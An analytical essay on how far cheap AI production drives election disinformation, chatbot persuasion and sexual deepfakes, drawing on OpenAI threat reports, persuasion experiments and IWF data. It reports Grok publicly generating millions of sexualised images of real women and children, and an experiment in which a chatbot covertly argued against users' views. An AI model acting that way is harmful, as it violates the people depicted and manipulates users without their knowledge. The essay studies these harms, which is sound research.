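OpenAI can report only the operators who use its models and get caught, so its sample probably leans towards careless ones. A more capable group running a model on its own computers would not appear in these cases. OpenAI learned of one such effort by accident, when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports on it. OpenAI also sells the technology whose effects it is judging, although the follower and view counts come from the platforms rather than from OpenAI.

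The evidence also leans towards operators who start with no audience. A foreign agency that invents a news page has to build a following from nothing, whereas a politician or celebrity who posts an AI fake may already have millions of followers. We can infer little about such people from the weak results of operators without an audience.

### What an operation's money pays for

Musser doesn't estimate content's share of a campaign's total cost, but he says the fixed costs of a hand-written campaign may dwarf the cost of the writing, because maintaining a large stock of accounts is often more expensive than producing posts. Where accounts cost more than posts, content makes up less than half of their combined cost. Even if content were free, the same money would then buy less than twice as much campaigning.

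Musser models an established outlet that has already paid for its accounts, so the main cost of each additional post is the writing. He estimates that a language model producing usable text three times out of four would save such an outlet about $3 million over ten million posts, with a plausible range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. The saving increases reach only if the outlet can spend it on more distribution. A newcomer benefits less because it must first build its accounts.

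Operators' own documents are consistent with this. The services on the Rybar list included running X and Telegram accounts and supplying a network of amplifiers, along with the paid publications. The same user edited another document that proposed an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. The Chinese operation described in the status reports used at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms, as well as AI. Neither source gives a full budget, so the missing percentage can't be calculated from them, but in both cases a good deal of the effort went into reaching people.

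### AI advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

Buying advertisements is the simplest way to turn money into distribution, and legal advertising leaves better records than covert operations do. Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to the journalism institute Poynter (cited in Deck, 2026). That is more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 elections, which implies a 2024 total of about $62,000 or less. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

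The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, had found 33 AI-generated ads in May, with about $20 million spent on them, and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By mid-October, spending had reached $137 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026) and the number of ads had reached 220 (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

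The October figures work out to an average of roughly $620,000 for showing each ad. If filming a conventional version had cost $30,000 (an invented figure), production would have been less than 5% of the total, and an AI tool that made it free would have saved the sponsor very little. The saving could matter more to a small campaign that spends $5,000 on showing an ad and could never have afforded to film one, but the average does not reveal such campaigns.

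These totals cover only the ads that researchers identified. They searched for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for signs of AI in the ads they were already tracking, then took spending estimates from AdImpact, an advertising analytics firm. No federal rule requires a label, and 69% of the ads found by September had none. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, put the unlabelled share of AI campaign videos above 70% in October. Because so many ads are unlabelled, Wesleyan's researchers say their count is too low. The count also includes ads that AI merely enhanced and ads that contain nothing false, so it covers more than disinformation.

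Even so, the $187 million spent on AI ads was under 3% of total ad spending for the election cycle. That total had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), though the two figures may come from different tallies.

None of this measures an effect on votes. The $187 million is what sponsors paid to show the ads, and many of them would have bought the same airtime for conventional ads made with cameras and actors. The thousandfold growth since 2024 therefore reflects a change in how sponsors made their ads more than in how much advertising voters saw. To measure the effect on votes, a researcher would need something like an experiment that randomly assigned some areas to see an AI ad and others a conventional one.

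Republican and Democratic campaigns could buy the same AI tools at the same prices, but Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Democrats, with few exceptions, had not been using AI in ads. Many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs. Whether each party used the tools depended on its staff's attitudes, even though production was cheap for both.

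Some AI ads have reached very large audiences. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an online ad in which James Talarico, a Texas Senate candidate, appears to sing about transgender children while wearing a dress. It drew millions of views. The sponsor, Citizens for Sanity, was an established conservative group. The view count doesn't separate paid views from voluntary ones or show how many viewers could vote in Texas.

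### How AI could make distribution cheaper

The argument so far depends on AI not affecting distribution. If AI also makes it cheaper to reach people, distribution becomes less of a constraint, and a large volume of false items becomes more dangerous.

Cheap production can itself attract people who distribute the content. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* attributes part of the rise of Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California in 2026, to widely shared AI videos. Fans made many of the videos without the campaign's involvement, and Pratt shared many of them on his own pages. This added the fans' small audiences to his large one, at almost no cost to him or them. Pratt was already a television personality, so his fame helped, but the fans could not easily have produced such videos five years earlier. This is the best evidence here that production costs had still been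 a constraint.

A more obvious route is to run large numbers of accounts that pose as people. Going by the Rybar batch, about 2,600 accounts the size of the smallest would match the views of the largest, if each drew 57 views and no two reached the same person. The Chinese status reports suggest that a state can run thousands of accounts. Running them takes labour, and AI agents can increasingly do that kind of work. If an operation spends 20% of its budget on content and 60% on running accounts (these figures are also invented), free content lets it buy a quarter more of everything else, while free content and free accounts together let it buy five times as much of what remains. An estimate that assumes AI saves money only on content would miss most of that change.

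So far, these campaigns have achieved less than the arithmetic allows. One of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI described in June had asked ChatGPT for help automating its work across several platforms, but OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. Instructions for the "Trolling Stone" operation required each fake account to post 20 times a day, but most of the comments appeared under articles that the operation had written itself. Platforms also remove fake accounts, so a campaign's losses grow with the number of accounts it runs. AI has so far helped mainly with creating accounts, which is easier than making them worth following.

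Recommendation systems, the software that chooses what each user sees next, may reward volume more directly. Some feeds test posts from unknown accounts on a few users and show the successful ones to many more. If one post in 10,000 takes off, a campaign that makes 100 posts has about a 1% chance of a hit, and one that makes 10,000 has about a 63% chance. Free production would then matter a great deal. But 10,000 versions of a dull message may all fail for the same reason, as with repeated attacks on one defence. The comparison of follower counts on X also can't settle the question for platforms where followers matter less.

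Chatbots can spread disinformation without social media feeds or followers. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election gets one answer, and if the chatbot has drawn on a planted article, that answer can repeat a falsehood that no account has shared. The fake institute and the invented Dr Godsin both left respectable-looking material on the open web, which a search-based chatbot might find. Reach figures based on followers, views and reactions would not count anyone who met the claims this way, so the low ratings in OpenAI's cases do not rule out this kind of exposure. The risk should be greatest in data voids, where a chatbot has few other pages to consult.

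Chatbots can also automate conversations with targets. In a romance scam that OpenAI disrupted, probably run from Cambodia, an AI receptionist chatted with young Indonesian men and led them towards human operators who took their money. The network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. But it still had to pay to reach the men through targeted advertisements, which OpenAI identified as a key driver of engagement.

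Phone calls may be an exception, because a campaign that already has voters' numbers needs no platform to rank its message and no followers to pass it on. Calling is expensive mainly because people have to do it. A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would soon call voters to argue for the party's candidates. If agents can do this for a few cents a call, the cost of delivery falls almost as far as the cost of writing has, and the campaign is limited by how many voters pick up and stay on the line.

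## Demand and persuasion as the constraint in disinformation

Several researchers argue that audience demand limits disinformation more than supply does. A voter who listens to a campaign's phone call may disbelieve the caller or already agree, and either way the call changes nothing, however cheaply the campaign placed it. The argument holds up well for articles, posts and fake pictures. It is harder to apply to conversations with chatbots, because large experiments since 2025 have shown that such conversations can change people's minds.

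### Why more, better or tailored falsehoods may find no takers

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier examine the common fears that generative AI will make false content more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

"Misinformation Reloaded? Fears about the Impact of Generative AI on Misinformation Are Overblown" argues that more supply spreads misinformation further only if false stories are scarce or many people want them and can't find them. Neither seems true. The internet already holds many false posts that nobody notices, and they are rarely behind a paywall, as good journalism often is. Demand is also easy to satisfy, because readers care more about the broad narrative than the details. For example, someone who is sure that officials rig elections doesn't need a rumour about a particular ballot box.

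Conspiracy theories are easy to find online all over the world but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which Simon, Altay and Mercier cite as evidence that demand varies separately from supply. This is suggestive, but corruption also gives people good reasons for suspicion, and it may lead more people to write such theories, so supply may differ too.

Making fakes more realistic may not make them more persuasive. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades, and some may leave their work crude on purpose because polish can make a picture look less authentic. AI also helps honest newsrooms. Because people see far more reliable content than misleading content, the increase in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger for misleading content before it gained more views from AI than reliable content did. For example, if reliable items get 99 views for every view of a misleading one, a 1%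 gain for reliable content adds about one view, and misleading content would have to double its views to match that. This calculation compares only total views, so it doesn't rule out serious harm from one convincing fake.

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that AI can write a personalised message but doesn't improve the systems that deliver it to the right person. The models of 2023 also had no direct information about their readers, and targeted political advertising had shown small effects even without AI. In a footnote, they mention the possibility that chatbots might befriend people on social media and then feed them misinformation, but set it aside as speculative. Scammers have since used chatbots to build relationships, as in the Cambodian case, so the footnote now deserves more attention than the rest of the argument about personalisation.

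In July 2025, Simon and Altay reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms had mattered much more than AI. They also stressed that people don't have to believe a story to share it. Some share a doubtful story because it would be interesting if true, and others because it helps their party.

Earlier research shows how hard it is to change votes. In American general elections, 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate, and nine further experiments on personal contact also averaged zero. Another experiment showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and even this much repetition had minimal effect. These results are also a benchmark for chatbots, because human canvassers can hold conversations too, and that has rarely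 changed votes in general elections.

Skeptics of the alarm give different reasons for their doubts. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) traces the limited use of deceptive deepfakes to legal and reputational risks, which lead influencers and political consultants to keep their use of AI obvious or to use it to promote someone. Social context then affects whether the content resonates. This explanation overlaps with the demand argument, since much of the reputational risk comes from audiences that dislike deception. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about anonymous operators, who have no reputation to lose.

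### The AI uses that WIRED collected in 2024

WIRED magazine kept a public list of AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, analysed all 78 cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They first judged whether each case showed an intent to deceive. A fake video of a candidate saying something she never said counted as deceptive, while parody, an openly translated speech and a chatbot's unintended error did not.

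The study found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. Of the 22 campaigning uses, 19 were meant to improve a campaign's material. One candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to speak to voters.

For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a photo editor or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The best-known American case was a phone message that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The man who made it said it took him 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A human impersonator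 could have recorded the same message. The saving from AI was trivial compared with the penalty, so the law did far more than production costs to discourage a repeat.

In the 2024 US election, the News Literacy Project, an American educational group, found simple non-AI fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, simple fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one.

The review is good evidence that people who wanted an occasional fake didn't need AI, but weaker evidence about large numbers of fakes. A few hundred dollars is little for one video, but a thousand videos at that price would cost several hundred thousand. The prices are the researchers' own estimates, and the list contains only what WIRED noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the list may have many gaps, though they add that a separate list, which the German Marshall Fund began in September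 2023, had only 133 entries.

Conversation is different because human labour made it expensive, as it did phone calls. In a 2026 experiment described below, researchers paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute chat. Whether the saving from using a chatbot matters depends on how well it persuades and whether anyone wants to talk to it.

### Cheaper messages and more persuasive ones

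If a disinformation campaign is limited by how few of its readers believe it, AI eases that limit only by making its articles more persuasive. Suppose an article reaches 10,000 people and persuades one in a thousand, or ten people. If AI writes an equally persuasive article for free, the campaign still persuades ten, unless it can spend the savings on reaching more readers. If AI writes an article that persuades three in a thousand, the campaign persuades thirty.

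For single messages, AI seems mostly to have made persuasion cheaper to produce rather than more effective. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) found that AI-written text can shift attitudes. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled comparisons with human persuaders and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. Results varied widely between settings, which may depend on how interactive the exchange was.

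A gain in persuasiveness may matter less than a gain in reach. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues this on the grounds that reach varies more than persuasiveness. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones.

### What conversation adds

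*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion through conversation. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 2.9 points (41%) further than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points (52%). The point figures are average shifts in agreement, not the percentage of people who switched sides. Earlier, smaller studies had not found such a gap.

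Telling the model about the participant raised its average effect by less than half a point, which supports the sceptics on personalisation. Telling it to offer facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. A small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) after the researchers had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a second model rated most persuasive. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive model without a leading laboratory's help.

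Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to pack in information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checks, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. But instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

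*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI and humans tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. AI beat ordinary volunteers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. Coaching the debaters with the same AI did not close the gap. This is much stronger evidence of an AI advantage than the 2025 meta-analysis offered, at least for written dialogue with fast, fact-heavy models.

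The source of the AI's advantage complicates the distinction between cheaper and more persuasive text. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI won by making more claims per conversation, which it could do because it could produce text at almost no cost. Cheap production therefore makes the AI more persuasive, provided that the other person keeps reading.

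Participants were also poor at noticing errors, and their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Simon and Altay had hoped that AI might persuade better when it argued for something true, citing an experiment in which a chatbot weakened belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones. The later evidence makes that protection look unreliable. But most of these experiments measured support for policies, and none shows how easily a chatbot could convince people of a particular false story.

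Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion in real political contests in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The team ran similar experiments on a Massachusetts ballot measure and around national elections in Canada and Poland. PsyPost reported in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that opinions shifted even among strong partisans.

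Some of these researchers contacted participants again later, and the effects had shrunk.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI's first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 experiments | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Some weeks | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with experts | Five to ten months | About 14% (from 12.9 points to 1.9) |

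A single conversation in spring would therefore have little effect left by an autumn election, though the human persuaders' effect in the contest had faded further and was no longer detectable. A campaign would need to hold its conversations close to the election or repeat them.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults whether they would sign a real petition with their name and email address. A short conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those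 who did.

This finding weakens one step in the demand argument, the sceptics' claim that false content changes little because it mostly reaches people who already agree with it. A persuasive chatbot could move people who agree but haven't acted to do something. Signing a petition takes almost no effort, so the same effect may not hold for harassment or violence, but false content could still do harm when it reaches people who already agree with it.

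### People who choose whether to listen

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid the participants. Someone who has agreed to discuss rail fares for ten minutes will usually do it, whereas an ordinary voter can close the window, so the experiments could overstate how persuasive AI is in practice. The experiments of Lin and colleagues could also understate it, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025) and may have been more guarded than an unsuspecting user.

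The size of the problem depends on how many people would choose to take part in a persuasive conversation. If a conversation moves each participant by 10 points, average opinion moves by 10 points when everyone takes part, but by only 0.2 when 2% of voters do. Those 2% may also be unusually hard to persuade, since people who like discussing politics tend to have firmer views.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) describe persuasion as requiring a voter first to receive a message and then to accept it. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements and a human advocate on video. Including the cost of getting voters to take part, they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The saving is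 modest although AI text is almost free, presumably because attention still costs money. They also judged that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. They used models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might be better at getting voters to accept a message without making it easier to reach them.

The most direct test is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and, after people had used it for four weeks, randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, some users with an ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

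The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If these effects are treated as shifts in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about one, which is too small to distinguish from zero with this sample.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap between the effects of the covert mentions and the open conversation. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. But even among users who did see it mentioned, views shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income, and seem to have much less effect than a sustained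 argument. Timing probably accounts for some of the rest, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert mentions were weeks old when their effect was measured.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried harder to persuade its users would risk losing them.

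Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and told it to be restrained. A company that trained a model for persuasion, or gave it biased sources, might make it more persuasive. But few people have fixed opinions on the issue used in the study, so persuasion should have been easier than in a presidential race. Ordinary use also seems to offer few opportunities for political persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. That share may grow, and it already amounts to many conversations.

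### Hard cases for the demand argument

After a disaster or an attack, people want details that nobody yet has. Simon, Altay and Mercier didn't find this unmet demand in normal times, so extra supply should matter most during breaking news. Two major false narratives spread in the United States in the weeks before the 2024 election, one about people eating pets and the other about federal relief after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. AI did not drive either, according to Bruce Schneier, a Harvard security expert quoted by PolitiFact. People met the demand with plain assertions, which cost nothing to produce.

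Pictures may be different, since anyone can claim that a street has flooded, but before AI few people could produce a convincing photograph of it within minutes. An old photograph with a new caption is often enough. When it isn't, for example because viewers know what the street looks like, AI can provide a fake that would have been hard to make in the few hours before real pictures arrive.

The argument is also harder to apply to local elections. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may fit best in close, polarised races where the main parties are equally able to reach voters, so that people already have all the partisan material they want. A town council race may instead be a data void, where many voters have no opinion of the candidates. The conversation experiments are also more relevant when there are few voters. If 150 people in a town agreed to talk to a campaign's chatbot and one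 in ten switched sides, the margin would change by 30 votes, which could decide a council seat but would be too small to matter in a national election. The switching rate is invented, and none of the experiments described here tested a council race.

Disinformation may be in short supply in small languages. A foreign propagandist once needed a fluent writer, and good machine translation removes that need. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that they rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media and can't rule out larger harm elsewhere. The counts from Bangladesh suggest that human-made fakes are plentiful outside rich countries too, but Bengali has well over 200 million speakers, so the counts don't show whether the same is true of a language with 200,000. Local speakers don't need AI to lie in their own language. AI therefore helps outsiders most, and its effect should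 depend on whether local readers trust unfamiliar sources.

Doubt about true recordings is the hardest case, because it requires no fake. A politician recorded saying something damaging can claim that AI made the recording. Researchers call the advantage this gives dishonest people the "liar's dividend". Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" recording years before today's AI tools existed, and that the success of such denials depends mainly on partisanship and trust in the speaker. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, list the liar's dividend among the real dangers of AI that their review doesn't cover.

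Viewers misjudge genuine material. Verdict, a technology news site, described a video of the British MP Rachael Maskell that circulated in 2024 and looked artificial, with her mouth apparently out of sync with her words. The video was real, but it showed a 2015 rally and people were passing it off as new, so anyone who checked only for AI would have missed the deception.

A false denial also has an advantage over a fake, because it can exploit people's scepticism instead of having to overcome it. Simon and Altay cite a pooled analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, in which participants distinguished true from false news well but tended to doubt true stories too much. Cheap production helps the liar indirectly, because "anyone could have made this" is a better excuse when it is true. The number of fakes in circulation may hardly matter. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the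 real problem for democracy*, Simon treats a gradual loss of trust in institutions as a bigger danger than AI's power to persuade voters. He attributes this loss mostly to careless use of AI by governments, parties and the media, and less to deliberate deception.

### Data that would refute the demand argument

The demand argument can become circular if its defenders infer demand from how much misinformation people read, because any amount would then fit the argument. A fair test has to measure demand separately, before supply changes. Researchers could record what people search for and which narratives they already accept, then track what they see after cheap AI content arrives.

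Good AI tools arrive at different times in different languages, which allows a test of whether demand, rather than supply, limits the consumption of disinformation. Suppose that a model begins to write well in one language a year before it does so in a similar one. If views of false content then rose among speakers of the first language who had shown no interest in such content, supply had been limiting consumption. A rise only among committed partisans would be weaker evidence against the demand view, since those who hold it already expect partisans to want more. Counting AI-made items would not test the view, because its supporters already accept that supply can grow.

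The evidence on chatbots does not show how many people would use a partisan one voluntarily. A campaign could offer a random sample of voters an openly partisan chatbot without paying them, and record how many start a conversation, how many stay for ten minutes and how they vote. If a tenth of them stayed for ten minutes and their opinions still differed from a control group's on election day, the constraint would be much looser than the covert experiment suggests. Repeated exposure also needs a longer test. Velez and colleagues saw no clear week-to-week growth in the effect over eight weeks, but people may use one assistant for years.

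Researchers need a separate study of what existing believers do. If AI conversations led them to threaten officials or disrupt polling stations more often, without changing the number of believers, the sceptics could be right about demand but wrong about the harm.

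## Sexual deepfakes, where production was the constraint

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent. Before AI, someone had to make one by hand. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that forgers could have made the election fakes they examined by hand for no more than a few hundred dollars each, which a political group can easily afford. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate usually can't afford that, and he would also have to find an editor willing to make it. AI tools remove both obstacles, so a saving that hardly matters in politics can determine whether a sexual image gets made.

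The rest of the attack chain is short. The maker is often the person who wanted the image, so he doesn't have to persuade anyone, and if he wants an audience, he can reach one through a school group chat. Suppose he needs ten hours to make the image by hand and one minute to send it. Production then takes 99.8% of his time, and a tool that makes the image in a minute cuts the total from 601 minutes to 2.

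### Harm from a single image

The victims are disproportionately women. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, cite earlier research on the consequences, which include severe distress, humiliation in front of people the victim knows, harassment and stalking. Names and other identifying details often accompany the images. The targets increasingly include private individuals the maker knows from school or work.

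Distribution still affects how much harm an image does, since a victim has more to fear from a picture on a public website than from one that two people have seen. The claim that every image does harm is weakest when the maker never shows the image to anybody, because the person in it may never find out. Many people would call it a violation anyway, and someone can use even an unpublished image for blackmail by threatening to publish it.

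The hundredth fake of one woman probably adds less harm than the first, while a hundred fakes that each show a different woman may harm all of them. The number of people depicted would therefore measure the harm better than the number of images, but most published counts are of images.

### The Grok episode

The largest counts are of images made by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is also available on his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to an Independent article that Newswav republished. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. It posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). The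 newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made a separate estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. With the help of AI, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, or about 3 million images if the sample is representative. This total includes men and children. CCDH's figure for women alone was almost 2 million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, and is close to the newspaper estimate above.

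CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. This figure is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images, but the true number could be lower, and the estimate is not a legal classification. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, so some users may have been altering pictures of themselves.

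Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. By mid-October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission is also investigating X, under a law that requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

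### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, counts more strictly. Its analysts assess each item against UK law, which treats an AI image as a photograph if it is realistic enough to pass for one. They find material through their own searches and reports from the public.

| Realistic AI-made material assessed by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
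|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | – |

The figures for videos and reports come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)'s *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and the 2025 figure for stills comes from its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The 2024 figure for stills is the IWF's two-year total of 15,036 minus the other numbers. The 2026 count comes from Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, and covers only still images.

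The IWF reported a 14% rise in AI-made abuse material for 2025. Still images fell by about a third, but videos rose from almost none to thousands. The average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so a few large collections can change the total considerably. Pandey's figure for the first half of 2026 is already well above the total for 2025, but the earlier counts are too uneven for six months to establish a trend.

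AI-made stills were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. Offenders who will accept any such image can already find a great many real ones, so production hardly constrains them. But someone who wants an image of a particular child, such as a classmate or a neighbour, often cannot find one, and AI can make it. The two kinds of demand overlap. The IWF also finds new AI images of children whose past abuse is well known to its analysts, and these images victimise the children again.

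### Reports from pupils and a search for politicians

In Britain, people under 18 can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a confidential service run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the helpline Childline. Since 2025 they have been able to mark an image as faked. They did so in 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the images met the legal threshold for abuse material in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the later ones. The children themselves judge whether an image was faked, and the category includes ordinary photo editing.

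These figures do not measure how common the experience is, because many victims tell nobody and others don't know that an image exists. To estimate that, researchers would have to survey a representative sample of pupils or adults, and even then they would miss victims who had never found out.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites that host sexual deepfakes or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They describe 46 women, about one in six of the women members, as "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The association was often indirect. In 22 cases, a page about the politician linked to AI tools for making such images, and in others only an old search result remained, sometimes for a picture that may never have existed. They found manipulated images still online for eight members, all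 of them women, or about 3% of the women in the parliament. That figure excludes anything in private chats, and it should not be applied to the general population because politicians are far more visible than most people.

### Better detection and older methods

The IWF's 2025 figures are some evidence that rising counts don't only reflect more people looking. The same organisation counted both videos and stills, and videos rose more than 260-fold while stills fell. Better detection alone would probably have raised both. Several video models that anyone could download came out that year, and IWF analysts noticed makers moving from stills to video. The IWF does not record this shift systematically. Its analysts may also have searched more often in places that host video, but that change would have to be enormous to account for the whole rise.

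The Grok counts don't depend on victims coming forward, because researchers sampled what the chatbot had published. Report Remove's counts do depend on children reporting, and any increase may partly reflect more of them learning to use the new option to mark an image as faked.

Forgers could already make fake sexual images by hand, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro trace the practice from darkroom composites to Photoshop. But manual work could not have matched Grok's volume. If a skilled editor needed ten minutes per image, 3 million images would take 500,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 5,700 editors over the same 11 days. Many of Grok's users presumably wouldn't have wanted an image enough to pay an editor, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the person shown.

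Requests for fakes are further evidence that production was scarce. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts on one request board, and 86.1% asked other users to make a fake sexual image of somebody, often a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate. People also asked for such images in the days of Photoshop, when they depended on skilled volunteers to make them. Growth economists would recognise these attempts to get round a shortage as a sign of a binding constraint.

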